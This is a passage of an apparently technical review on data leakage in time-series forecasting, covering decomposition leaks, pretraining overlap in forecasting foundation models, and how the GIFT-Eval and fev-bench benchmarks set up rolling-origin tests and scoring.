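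Quilty tested the backward-looking filters on daily water demand in Montreal, where models using them beat several models without wavelets and a recent wavelet model that had the leak. For electricity demand, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *VMDNet*, applied VMD separately to each input window of 336 hours, so no data from after the forecast origin could enter the decomposition. They compared their network with six others on hourly data from Poland, New England and New South Wales, at three horizons each. Their network was the most accurate in eight of the nine tests and second in the other.

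They also removed parts of the network to see which ones mattered, using the Polish data and a two-week horizon:

| Version | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.231 |
| No decomposition | 0.249 |
| Decomposition, but no frequency inputs or separate branch for each component | 0.287 |

Removing the decomposition raised the error by 7.8%. Keeping it but removing the parts designed to handle it raised the error even more. Decomposing short windows produces components that are poorly separated and vary from window to window, which an ordinary network may not handle well. The extra computation took only about 1.7 milliseconds per window.

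The evidence is less encouraging for short series. *Time series forecasting with a prior wavelet-based denoising step* (Bašta, 2018) used wavelets to remove noise from the yearly series of M3, the predecessor of M4, before applying standard forecasting models. After trying many settings, Bašta concluded that the denoising step was generally not advisable.

### How common the error is

*A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 published papers from various fields that decomposed all the data once and then split the components. The 2021 paper on electricity load states that most work using decomposition does it improperly. Quilty identified around 110 papers on wavelet forecasting in hydrology and water resources from 2014 to 2018, in addition to the roughly 100 from 2003 to 2013 found in a review by Nourani and colleagues. Quilty described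 many recent studies as unusable for real forecasts, but did not report how many had the error. The mistake is widespread, but none of these sources reports how often it occurs in a defined sample of papers.

Feng and colleagues reported that decomposing the entire series before training was still the prevalent practice in 2025, even after the early warnings. They added that some researchers now split the data first but then decompose each part as a whole, which leaves the leak inside each part.

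### Filled gaps, seasonal totals and input windows

Other kinds of preprocessing can leak in the same way. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026) forecasts what will happen to meltwater lakes on glaciers and identifies three common sources of leakage. Centred smoothing carries signs of a lake's drainage into the days before it. Attaching whole-season statistics to every day does the same over a longer period. Filling gaps by interpolation is easier to overlook. If a missing reading for day 10 is filled with the average of days 9 and 11, a model can recover day 11 as twice the filled value minus day 9. All three steps are harmless in a retrospective inventory of lakes and are errors only in forecasting.

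Researchers also disagree about how much harm comes from building the input rows before splitting the data. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on 1,462 days of temperature data using an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. They compared building all the rows before splitting them with splitting the series first and building rows within each part. The table shows how much lower the root mean squared error was when they built the rows first, with ten days of inputs.

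| Days ahead | 80/20 split | 70/10/20 split | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

The small effects in the first two columns are expected. If the test starts on day 1,171, its first row can use days 1,161–1,170 as inputs without leakage, because a forecaster would have known them. Building the rows before splitting them in time order leaks only at horizons longer than one day, when the targets of the last few training rows fall after the first test origin. Purging those rows prevents this leak.

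In ten-fold cross-validation, the rows just after each test block have test values among their inputs, so a larger effect is plausible. But the 19.3% may not be due to leakage alone. With the rows built first, the ten-fold error fell from 1.86 one day ahead to 1.68 two days ahead, although forecasting further ahead should be harder. The errors of the ten runs without the leak also varied widely at two days, with a mean of 2.09 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Both versions also trained on folds that came after the test block, so neither imitated real forecasting.

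## Pretrained forecasting models: leakage from overlapping series

Forecasters can prevent leakage when decomposing a river's flow by repeating the decomposition at every origin, because they control every step of the fitting. They don't control how a downloaded pretrained model was trained, and its forecasts depend on all the series its developers used, including any data from after the forecast origin.

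Splitting a series in time order is enough to prevent leakage for a method fitted to that series alone, but not for a model trained on many. Suppose a forecaster tests a pretrained model from origin 96 of the 120-month example, and the model's training data run to month 120. If those data include the example series, they contain the outcomes the model must predict. If they include only other series that rose and fell with it during months 97–120, the model may still have learned something about those months. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) call these two problems direct and indirect leakage.

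### Direct leakage: the test series in the training data

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models presented at leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. They identified 401 datasets, of which only 6% (about 24) were absent from every model's pretraining and fine-tuning data.

The overlaps arise because each team chooses its own data. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on the Australian electricity demand series, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on the same series as unseen data. Dataset names are an unreliable guide to overlaps. Elecdemand is part of the Australian data with its values divided by 1,000, and another electricity dataset circulates under three names. Two collections contain ride-share datasets that cite the same source, but one dataset holds Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a benchmark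 built from recent data, adds that leaked series are hard to spot by eye because numbers lack the obvious meaning of text.

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) used *GIFT-Eval*, a benchmark of 23 datasets, to test how much direct leakage can matter. The original Moirai model's training data included some of the benchmark's datasets, so they retrained Moirai on a collection without them and compared the two versions. The table shows percentage errors on five-minute traffic data from Seattle, divided by those of a seasonal naive forecast.

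| Model size | Training data | 4 hours ahead | 40 hours | 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | with overlap | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Small | without | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Base | with overlap | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Base | without | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Large | with overlap | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Large | without | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The overlap lowered the small model's error by 3% to 7%, but it lowered the large model's by 61% at 40 hours. Memory of the test period accounts for only part of this. The retrained model had no Seattle data, not even from the earlier years that a forecaster could legitimately have used, so it also had less information about how traffic there usually behaves.

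The effect did not appear in daily data from another transport dataset, where the original Moirai did worse than the retrained one at all three sizes. Meyer and colleagues average the whole comparison and conclude that larger models and longer horizons benefit more from leakage. The Seattle results are broadly consistent with this, but the averages are unreliable because several of the published hourly figures for Seattle are identical to those for the other transport dataset, apparently through a copying error.

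### Audits of released models

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, came closer to isolating the effect of memory. Chronos's training data include daily rainfall from one group of US weather stations but not from neighbouring stations in the same network. Yang and colleagues matched 299 windows from the first group value by value with Chronos's training files, then compared them with 300 windows from the neighbours. All the windows came from 2010–2014. In each window, the model received 512 days of rainfall and forecast the next 64.

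Chronos did slightly worse on the windows from its training data. Five models from other families also did slightly worse on those windows, although their published training data contain neither group. This suggests that rainfall at those stations is harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues calculated that training on a window could have lowered Chronos's cross-entropy loss by at most about 5%, or just under 6% when they allowed for neighbouring stations recording the same storms. Cross-entropy is lower when a model gives more probability to what happened. The study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more, so its results put an upper limit on the effect but don't show that there was none.

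MASE would have been useless for this test. About 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days, and Chronos models of very different sizes had identical MASE on at least 97% of windows.

Yang and colleagues also trained six models further on data that included planted copies of known windows. A Chronos model with 46 million parameters needed 20 exposures to an exact copy before its fit to that window improved detectably more than its fit to windows that weren't planted. TimesFM needed about ten exposures, and the small Moirai showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training would have included each day of the rainfall records only about once, and almost never a whole window, which probably explains why Yang and colleagues found no advantage. TimesFM also showed this effect with near-copies and with blends of a window and other series, so removing exact duplicates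 from its training data might not prevent leakage.

These results are compatible with the Seattle figures, where the small Moirai also gained little. Yang and colleagues couldn't train the large Moirai stably, so their experiment doesn't show whether that model memorises more.

Most users can't match test data with training files and have to infer leakage from how the model performs. A low error is poor evidence, because any good model forecasts a smooth seasonal series well. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead train the model briefly on the suspect dataset and measure

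relative fall in error / distance the model's parameters moved.

A high ratio suggests that the model had little left to learn. To avoid mistaking an easy dataset for a leaked one, the paper compares the model's ratio with those of four reference models that were not pretrained on time series.

Li and colleagues applied this audit to six pretrained models and 137 datasets, using the developers' documentation to label each dataset as leaked or clean. The best version of the audit had a balanced accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They then audited the same models on 50 datasets from the TIME benchmark, which its creators assembled after the models' release, and flagged only eight of the 300 combinations of model and dataset. This false alarm rate is low, but with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 the audit must also miss a lot of real leakage, so a clean result is weak evidence that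 a dataset is new to a model.

### Indirect leakage: related series that cover the test period

The rainfall comparison doesn't measure indirect leakage, because the neighbouring stations recorded many of the same storms. The typical window from a neighbour had a correlation of 0.63 with the best match among the five nearest stations in Chronos's training data. A linear forecast based on perfect recall of that station's rainfall over the same days could therefore explain 0.63² ≈ 40% of the variance. But Chronos receives no place or date with a series, so it would first have to identify the period from the values before the forecast origin.

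Rodrigo and Ortiz showed in 2024 how much this leakage can lower measured error when the series are closely related. Meyer and colleagues recount that the pair used daily passenger and traffic figures for Madrid's metro, buses, trains and roads, and kept the metro series out of the training data. One model trained on the other series only up to the start of the metro's test period, and a second trained on them to the end of it. The mean absolute error on the metro series was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, which is 43% lower.

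Nearly all the training series in the Madrid experiment were related to the test series, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more mixed collection, using the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small transformer, a type of neural network, from scratch on 484 series. Of these, 477 came from two non-financial collections, and seven were stock indices from Brazil, France, Germany, the United States (the Dow Jones), Britain, Japan and Canada. They excluded the S&P 500 from training and tested the model on its 2020 values.

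The two training sets differed only in the dates of the seven indices, which ran from 2015 to 2019 in one set and from 2016 to 2020 in the other. The second set therefore included the crash and partial recovery but was about the same size. About 1,600 of its 205,859 observations (0.8%) came from the test year.

Meyer and colleagues trained each version with ten random seeds. Up to 1 May, the error on the S&P 500 averaged about 217 points without the 2020 data and 190 with them, a reduction of 12%. The version with the 2020 data was better for eight of the ten seeds. After 1 May, the averages were almost identical, at 108.3 and 108.7.

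The 27-point difference has a standard error of about 10 across the seeds, so random variation in training is an unlikely explanation. However, all ten runs forecast the same index through the same crash. The set ending in 2019 also contained no comparable crash, so some of the advantage may come from learning what crashes look like in general, which a model could have learned legitimately from 2008. Separating the two effects would require a third training set that included the 2008 crash but not the 2020 one.

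Meyer and colleagues expect large pretrained models to be more susceptible to this leakage because such models can memorise subtler patterns. That is plausible, but related series may be a much smaller share of a large collection. The planted copies in the rainfall study also had little effect until the models had trained on them repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the effect in real pretrained models is still largely unknown.

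### Matching segments in M4

The M4 competition shows that related series can leak future values even without a pretrained model. *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called the correlator. It compared the last 14 days of each daily series with every 14-day stretch, in any of the 4,227 daily series, that had at least 14 more days of data after it. If the best match had a correlation of at least 0.9999, the correlator rescaled the 14 days after that match and used them as the forecast. It skipped matches that would have made the forecast much more variable than the series' recent past.

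The correlator found a match for 518 series. On these, its OWA was 0.092, meaning that its errors were less than a tenth as large as those from repeating the last value. Using it for these series, 12% of the daily set, lowered the OWA on the whole set from 0.995 to 0.903. The team's actual entry scored 0.930 because of two programming errors.

M4's organisers published the series' starting dates only after the competition, so entrants could not have known whether their forecasts involved look-ahead. Ingel and colleagues then found that 26% of the correlator's forecasts had used values from after the dates they were predicting. When they allowed only earlier values, the OWA was still 0.917. They attribute the remaining gain to faults in the data that would remain under a strict rule about dates, such as series that repeat themselves, contain rearranged pieces of other series or carry the wrong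 starting date.

Forecasters can search for such matches before a test. *tsdataleaks* (2024) describes an R package that does this with correlations. In the yearly series of M1, the first M competition, the package found seven matches. Three of them would have helped an entrant, of which two were exact copies and one was a rescaled copy. The search requires access to the training series, so forecasters can't use it to check a model whose developers keep their training data private.

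### Whether another frequency counts

Developers disagree about whether a model may train on hourly data and be tested on daily totals from the same source. According to Meyer and colleagues, the developers of TimesFM, TiRex and the benchmark fev-bench treat different frequencies as practically independent. The developers of Moirai-MoE and FlowState designed their models to exploit patterns shared across frequencies.

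The argument for treating hourly and weekly versions of a series as independent is that a model uses a limited number of past values, and these look very different at different frequencies. For example, 512 hourly values cover about three weeks, while 512 weekly values cover almost ten years. A model trained on the hourly version may therefore be unable to recognise the weekly one.

Meyer and colleagues argue that versions of a series at different resolutions are dependent. The versions remain highly correlated when matched by date, and a model that captures the general course of a series should recognise it at any resolution. Developers who advertise this ability can't easily assume when testing that their model lacks it.

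The amount of information that could leak depends on the direction. Seven daily values determine the weekly total exactly, so training on daily data can reveal everything about a weekly test. The reverse reveals less. If the daily values are independent with variance σ², knowing their weekly average leaves a variance of

σ²(1 − 1/7) = 0.86σ²

for each day, so the weekly data explain only 14% of the daily variation.

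Both directions count as leakage because the training data contain information that wasn't available at the forecast origin. The Madrid and stock market experiments don't show how much this leakage improves the score, because each used related series of the same frequency. Excluding every version is safer where possible. The developers of TiRex and another model, Toto, took a similar precaution with several versions of the same solar power data because they couldn't establish exactly how the versions overlapped.

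*A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency* (2025) avoids overlapping series by pretraining networks only on proprietary and synthetic data, then testing them on 15 public competition datasets. This works for comparing network designs, but it can't show whether a model that someone else has already trained saw the test series. Proprietary series could still share shocks with the test data if they cover the same dates.

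### What memorised data do to combination weights

As with Chronos-Bolt in AutoGluon's benchmark, the overlap can affect the weighting segment, the test segment or both. If a model's training data end at month 96, a test from origin 96 has no overlap with them, but the model's forecasts of months 61–96 are not held out.

Suppose a pretrained model and a statistical method have uncorrelated errors, each with a mean squared error of 4 on new data. The best weight on each is 0.5, which gives the combination a mean squared error of 2. Now suppose the pretrained model has memorised the months in the weighting segment, so its mean squared error there is 1. Its weight then becomes 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

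| Segments memorised | Weight on pretrained model | Test error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Weighting only | 0.8 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Test only | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.72 |

When the model has memorised only the weighting segment, the test score is accurate, but the combination is worse than it should be. Comparing it with an equally weighted average, which scores 2.00 on the same months, would reveal the problem. When the model has memorised both segments, the combination looks better on the test than the average, which would score 1.25, but is 36% worse on new data.

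Small leaks do little harm here because the harm grows with the square of the error in the weight. If leakage lowered the pretrained model's absolute error by 12%, as in the stock market experiment, the model's weight would rise to 0.57 and the combination's mean squared error on new data would rise by less than 2%. If leakage lowered the absolute error by 43%, as in Madrid, the weight would rise to 0.76 and the combination's mean squared error would rise by 27%. These figures assume that the pretrained model's squared error falls in proportion to the square of its absolute error.

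Base methods usually have correlated errors, which makes the weights more sensitive to leakage. With a correlation of 0.8, the 12% leak would raise the weight to 0.82 and the combination's error by about 4%. A rule that selects a single method can be even more sensitive. If the statistical method is really 10% more accurate, a 12% leak is enough to make the rule select the pretrained model instead.

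### Testing only after the last training cutoff

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data and making the benchmark responsible for preventing leakage. If the latest date in any compared model's training data is t, every test observation must come from t + 1 or later. This prevents both direct and indirect leakage, because no training series can cover the test period. *It's TIME* warns that data from separate periods can still depend on each other, but when all the training data precede the test data, every forecaster relies on this dependence. The segment used to learn a combination's weights must also come after t.

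That requirement is hard to meet for low-frequency series. The five windows and one test window of the AutoGluon example need six years of monthly data at a 12-month horizon, but only 12 days of hourly data at a 48-hour horizon. Each new model with a later cutoff also moves the boundary for every model in the comparison, so the organisers have to discard some of the test data and rerun the older models. They also need to know the cutoffs, which developers may not disclose.

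Recent test periods are often short. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compares forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones. It tests them only on hours after the newest model was released on 15 October 2026. Because the study appeared in November, the test covers less than seven weeks of one autumn, and a model that does well then may not do well in spring.

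Newer data can also be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage. Yang and colleagues found that Chronos had a lower loss on rainfall data from after June 2024 than on 2010–2014 data from the same pool of stations, although the later data could not have been in its training set. This gap was about twice as large as the gap in loss between stations inside and outside the training data. A forecaster therefore can't measure leakage by comparing a model's scores on data from before and after its training cutoff, but can still fairly compare several models on the same later data.

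### Live benchmarks

Researchers can still reuse a holdout when the test data come from after a model's release, because the outcomes already exist when they run the forecasts. Live benchmarks, such as the FluSight challenge for influenza, prevent this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known.

Impermanent, a live benchmark that Garza and colleagues introduced in 2026, applies this to pretrained models. According to the Nordic electricity study, every model must submit point and probabilistic forecasts for the next horizon at each cutoff, and the organisers score them as the data arrive. The series are counts of activity on GitHub, such as code uploads and reported issues. Garza and colleagues evaluated four pretrained models, including Chronos-2. Rankings on these series may not carry over to electricity or retail sales, which have different seasonal patterns and causes.

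*LiveHouse-TS* (2026) introduces another live benchmark, and the TS-Arena platform lets forecasters register predictions in advance. The Nordic study also keeps a live log alongside its main test. A scheduled job issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after its midnight origin, using only data up to midnight, so the first few target hours have already passed but most are still in the future.

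## GIFT-Eval and fev-bench: rolling-origin evaluation in benchmarks

Live benchmarks take months to produce results, so developers still compare most pretrained models on fixed collections of past series. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are two of the largest. Both use rolling origins, but they differ in how many windows they test on, when models are retrained and what data they leave for learning combination weights.

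### How GIFT-Eval divides a series

Aksu and colleagues reserve the final 10% of each dataset for testing and divide it into consecutive, non-overlapping windows whose length is the forecast horizon. The last window before the test data is used as validation data for tuning neural networks. Well-known datasets such as M4 keep their established horizons. Others can have a short horizon and two more that are 10 and 15 times as long. There are 97 configurations in total, each a combination of dataset, frequency and horizon.

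Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, give the formula for the number of windows:

windows = 0.1 × T / H, rounded up, with a maximum of 20,

where T is the length of the shortest series in the dataset. The hourly weather data from Jena in Germany have 8,784 time points, or 366 days. At H = 48, the formula gives 878.4/48 = 18.3, so there are 19 windows. The longer horizons get only two each.

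| Horizon | Windows | Validation hours | Test hours | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 19 | 7,825–7,872 | 7,873–8,784 | 10.4% |
| 480 | 2 | 7,345–7,824 | 7,825–8,784 | 10.9% |
| 720 | 2 | 6,625–7,344 | 7,345–8,784 | 16.4% |

Because of the rounding, the test period can take up much more than 10% of the series. Any dataset whose shortest series has at most 10H observations gets a single window. The shortest yearly series in M4 has 19 values including the test period, and its only window, six years long, covers almost a third of them.

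In the table, the validation window for the 48-hour horizon lies inside the test periods of both longer horizons, and the validation window for 480 hours lies inside the test period for 720. A forecaster who learns combination weights at a short horizon and reuses them at a longer one would therefore be using test data. To share one set of weights across all three horizons, the forecaster has to learn them only from data up to hour 7,344.

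One validation window is also very little to learn from. At H = 48, it covers two days. The dataset has 21 weather variables, so each base method has 1,008 errors, but they all come from the same two days. A forecaster can take more windows from the training data, as AutoGluon does. At H = 720, using five windows for weighting would leave 3,744 hours for the first fit.

### How fev-bench divides a series

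Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, assembled 100 forecasting tasks from public data, of which 46 include additional inputs such as prices or weather. They generally give each dataset one horizon that suits its use, such as 168 hours for energy demand, because testing the same data at several horizons produces correlated results. The maximum number of windows depends on the number of series:

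| Series in the dataset | Maximum windows |
|---|---|
| fewer than 10 | 20 |
| 10 to 2,000 | 10 |
| more than 2,000 | 1 |

At least 2H + 1 observations must come before the first window. For the daily Jena data, with 366 values and H = 28, that is 57 observations. Eleven non-overlapping windows leave 58 observations and a twelfth would leave only 30, so the task has 11 windows, which cover the last 308 days. The hourly version has 20 windows of 24 hours, which cover only the last 20 days.

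Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, 45 have 20 windows and eight have only one. Three of those eight come from the M5 sales data, which has 30,490 series. Under the rule, a large number of series substitutes for more origins, but in M5 one of the winner's models went from best to worst between two successive windows.

### Skill scores and win rates

fev-bench measures point forecasts by MASE and probabilistic forecasts by a scaled quantile loss, which divides the quantile loss by the same historical seasonal error. Each model's errors are first averaged over the windows of a task. If E(r) is the model's average error on task r, B(r) is that of a seasonal naive forecast and there are R tasks, then

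skill score = 1 − exp[(1/R) Σ ln(E(r)/B(r))].

The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. With ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.25 on three tasks, the product is 0.5, its cube root is 0.79 and the skill score is 21%. Halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out, whereas the arithmetic mean of those two ratios would be 1.25. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme result cannot dominate.

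The win rate is the probability that a model has a lower error than a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half a win. It contains the same information as the average rank, which is one of the scores GIFT-Eval uses. Among M models,

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1).

A win rate of 91.4% among 21 models therefore corresponds to an average rank of 2.7.

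The table shows part of the published results for probabilistic forecasts. The statistical combination, which came sixth in M4, is the median of the forecasts from simple methods.

| Model | Win rate | Skill score | Tasks with reported training overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 0 |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 1 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 10 |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% | 0 |
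| Moirai-2.0 | 67.4% | 39.3% | 28 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0% | 38.9% | 0 |
| Statistical combination | 45.5% | 20.7% | – |
| ARIMA | 41.4% | 21.3% | – |
| Exponential smoothing | 33.0% | −26.8% | – |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% | – |

The two scores can rank methods very differently. Exponential smoothing won more often than the seasonal naive forecast, but its skill score was far below zero because its failures were much larger than its successes. On point forecasts, the statistical combination had a skill score of 16.4%, compared with 11.6% for ARIMA and 2.3% for exponential smoothing. The combination's result is probably a little too low, because it exceeded the six-hour time limit on four tasks and received the seasonal naive score on them. The statistical methods were also given only the latest 1,000 observations of each series, while most of the pretrained models could use between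 2,000 and 16,000.

These rankings change quickly. When GIFT-Eval launched, Salesforce, whose researchers built it, reported that PatchTST ranked first and the large version of Moirai second. In the fev-bench results, PatchTST, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, wins only 45.9% of comparisons. All nine pretrained models tested there won more often, with Sundial the lowest of them at 48.0%. By the time Salesforce published *Introducing Moirai 2.0*, GIFT-Eval had 27 submissions, 14 of them from pretrained models. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, is not in the fev-bench table, but its developers report that it ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks.

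### What the bootstrap covers

To check whether chance could explain one model's lead over another, Shchur and colleagues draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, recompute the comparison, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If a model beats another on 60 of 100 tasks, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so a win rate much below 60% would not be strong evidence that the model is better. Chronos-2's lead over every other model was significant. The difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 was not, and their skill scores imply that their errors differ by only 0.7%.

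The bootstrap resamples tasks but not origins. It uses errors already averaged over each task's windows, so a model that was slightly better in all 20 windows can get the same score as one that was much better in one window and worse in the rest. A task with one window also counts as much as a task with 20.

Some of the variation between origins enters the interval indirectly. If a task's result is noisy because it has few windows, that noise adds to the spread between tasks, which the bootstrap measures. This works only if the noise is independent across tasks. But fev-bench includes one set of transformer measurements at four frequencies and the Jena weather data at three, so an unusual period can affect several tasks at once. In the extreme case of 100 tasks forming 50 identical pairs, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √2. A fuller analysis would resample groups of related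 tasks, and blocks of neighbouring origins within each task.

### Self-reported training overlap

Both benchmarks consist of public data, so a pretrained model may have been trained on the test series. Shchur and colleagues require developers to declare, for each task, whether training included any part of the dataset at the same frequency. The rule covers both the test data and the earlier history, which a forecaster would use to learn combination weights. However, it doesn't cover other frequencies, so developers who trained a model on the hourly Jena data can declare no overlap with the daily task.

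When a developer reports that a model's training data overlaps with a task, the organisers replace the model's result with Chronos-Bolt's, so 28 of Moirai-2.0's 100 results come from Chronos-Bolt. Dropping the affected tasks for one model would make its scores incomparable with the others, and dropping them for everyone would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks flagged for any other model, the ranking didn't change. The replacement removes the reward for training on the test data, but a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt would score better by declaring an overlap.

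GIFT-Eval also relies on disclosure to flag results, and it supplies a separate pretraining collection that excludes the test datasets. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (Saha and Shmakov, 2026) introduces iAmTime, a model trained on that collection and on Chronos's training data, after removing datasets that overlapped with the benchmarks. The paper reports no overlap with either benchmark and better forecasts than earlier pretrained models on both. The reliability of such a declaration depends on how well the developers searched for duplicates.

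Shchur and colleagues see no practical alternative for a public benchmark. Live benchmarks are too slow for developing models, and hiding the test data would require limits on submissions and prevent researchers from seeing which series their model forecasts badly.

### Sparse and dense windows

Xue and colleagues criticise GIFT-Eval's windows as too few, especially at long horizons, where one or two windows make the result depend heavily on where they happen to fall. Their own benchmark, QuitoBench, contains 1,290 series of application traffic from the payment platform Alipay. It moves the origin forward one step at a time, which gives

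windows = test length − H + 1.

The 1,536 test hours give 1,489 windows at H = 48 and 1,025 at H = 512. GIFT-Eval's formula would give 20 and 3 for the same series. However, the paper's stated cutoff date is inconsistent with this test length. It leaves only 552 test hours, which would reduce the number of windows at H = 512 from 1,025 to 41.

As with a stride of 1 in the 120-month example, the extra windows add less information than one would expect from their number. The 1,025 windows of 512 hours contain the same 1,536 outcomes as three windows laid end to end. Suppose a model's error for a given hour were the same from every origin, and errors for different hours were independent. The average over all 1,025 windows would then count hours in the middle up to 512 times and the first and last hours only once, so its variance would be about 25% higher than that of the simple average over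 the three windows.

Real errors vary with the forecast origin, and dense windows average out this variation. They also keep the result from depending on the time of day at which the windows start. That dependence may explain why multi-layer stacking failed on the solar data. But dense windows can't show how a model performs in another season.

The next table compares the three designs from the point of view of someone building a combination.

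| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | QuitoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins per series | 1–20 | 1–20 | 79–1,489 |
| Distance between origins | H | H | 1 |
| Training of task-specific neural networks | once, before the test | again at each origin | once, before the test |
| Data set aside for validation | one window | none | about a fifth of the series |

fev-bench doesn't set aside a segment for learning combination weights, but it provides all the data before each origin. A forecaster can therefore learn the weights from earlier windows, including test windows whose outcomes are already known at that origin. Retraining the base methods for every window takes a lot of computation, but forecasts can be reused if the windows are laid end to end. With 20 test origins and five weighting windows for each, each base method then needs 25 fits instead of 120. This approach is limited when the history is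 short. In the daily Jena task, only 58 days of data are available at the first origin, so one 28-day weighting window leaves 30 days for fitting.

### How evaluation choices change the ranking

The choice of datasets can determine which method wins a benchmark. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 methods on every possible subset of 13 datasets. Papers that introduce new methods typically use three to six datasets. An author who picked the most favourable of the 715 possible sets of four for each method could present 46% of the methods as the winner and 77% as one of the top three. Increasing the number of datasets from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The recent neural networks were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than the classical methods.

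fev-bench's 100 tasks make its ranking more stable, but not completely. On a subset of 20 tasks that its designers chose to be representative, TabPFN-TS rises from fourth to second by skill score. When every frequency counts equally, which gives monthly and yearly data more influence, the statistical combination's win rate rises from 45.5% to 52.7%. It then overtakes a neural network that had been ahead of it. In QuitoBench, the amount of history matters more. With 96 past values, neural networks trained on the data had about 25% lower error than the pretrained models, while with 576 or more the pretrained models were about 15% better.

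In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) studied the effect of aggregation at Field Nation, a marketplace for technical field work. They forecast the monthly value of work six months ahead for the whole market and for each of 1,887 customers. The company's existing method takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth.

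On the market total, tested at 22 origins, this baseline came second of 19 methods, and none was significantly better. For individual customers, tested at eight origins three months apart, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. At each of these eight origins, the researchers used only earlier data to retrain the five methods that learn from all customers together. When both tests used the same 19 methods and eight origins, the baseline still came second on the market total and 17th for individual customers, so the different numbers of methods and origins do not explain the drop.

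The ups and downs of individual customers largely cancel in the total, which typically moves by 7% of its average level in a month, compared with 32% for the median customer. Almost any seasonal method can forecast such a smooth series. Dividing the customers into 5, 25, 125 and 625 groups moved the baseline steadily down the ranking. On the M5 data, a similar baseline came first of seven for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores. On Australian tourism data, where even the detailed series are smooth, the baseline also fell from first to last, but only one of its six competitors was significantly better.

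For each customer, Field Nation's live system ranks the methods by their errors at earlier origins and averages the forecasts from the best three that pass checks for bias and sufficient history. This reduced error by 23.5% relative to the baseline and closed 55% of the gap between the baseline and the best single method chosen with hindsight. Using one neural network for every customer closed 52% of the gap, so choosing methods separately for each customer added little.

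Leakage may have affected this result, because the origins are three months apart but the horizon is six months. The previous origin's forecast window therefore ends three months after the current origin. Unless the researchers left those months out, the rule could use half of the outcomes it was being tested on. When they repeated the test with origins six months apart, which removes the overlap, the rule still closed 55% of the gap. On M5, the same change reduced the figure from 64.7% to 60.5%.

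### A simple combination against TimesFM-3

A model that ranks high on a broad benchmark may not have an advantage on a particular kind of data. Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods on their sample of 1,000 monthly M4 series, using up to three origins per series, 12 months apart. Each forecast covered 18 months, so neighbouring windows overlapped by six months. They averaged the errors for each series before testing for differences, to avoid treating overlapping windows as independent evidence.

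| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Equal weights: Theta, exponential smoothing, ARIMA | 0.907 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.914 |
| ARIMA | 0.923 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.951 |
| Theta | 0.970 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.280 |

The equally weighted combination had the lowest error, but its lead over TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant (p = 0.27 after correction for multiple tests). TimesFM-3 was significantly better than exponential smoothing and Theta, two of the combination's three members. Its quantile loss was slightly lower than the combination's (0.363 against 0.365), although its 80% intervals contained only 76.5% of the outcomes.

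The length of the history affected this comparison too. At the last origin alone, TimesFM-3 and the combination both had a MASE of 0.929 with the full history. With only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 scored 1.046 and the combination 1.096, because the classical methods had just two yearly cycles to learn a seasonal pattern from. With 48 months, the combination was again slightly ahead.

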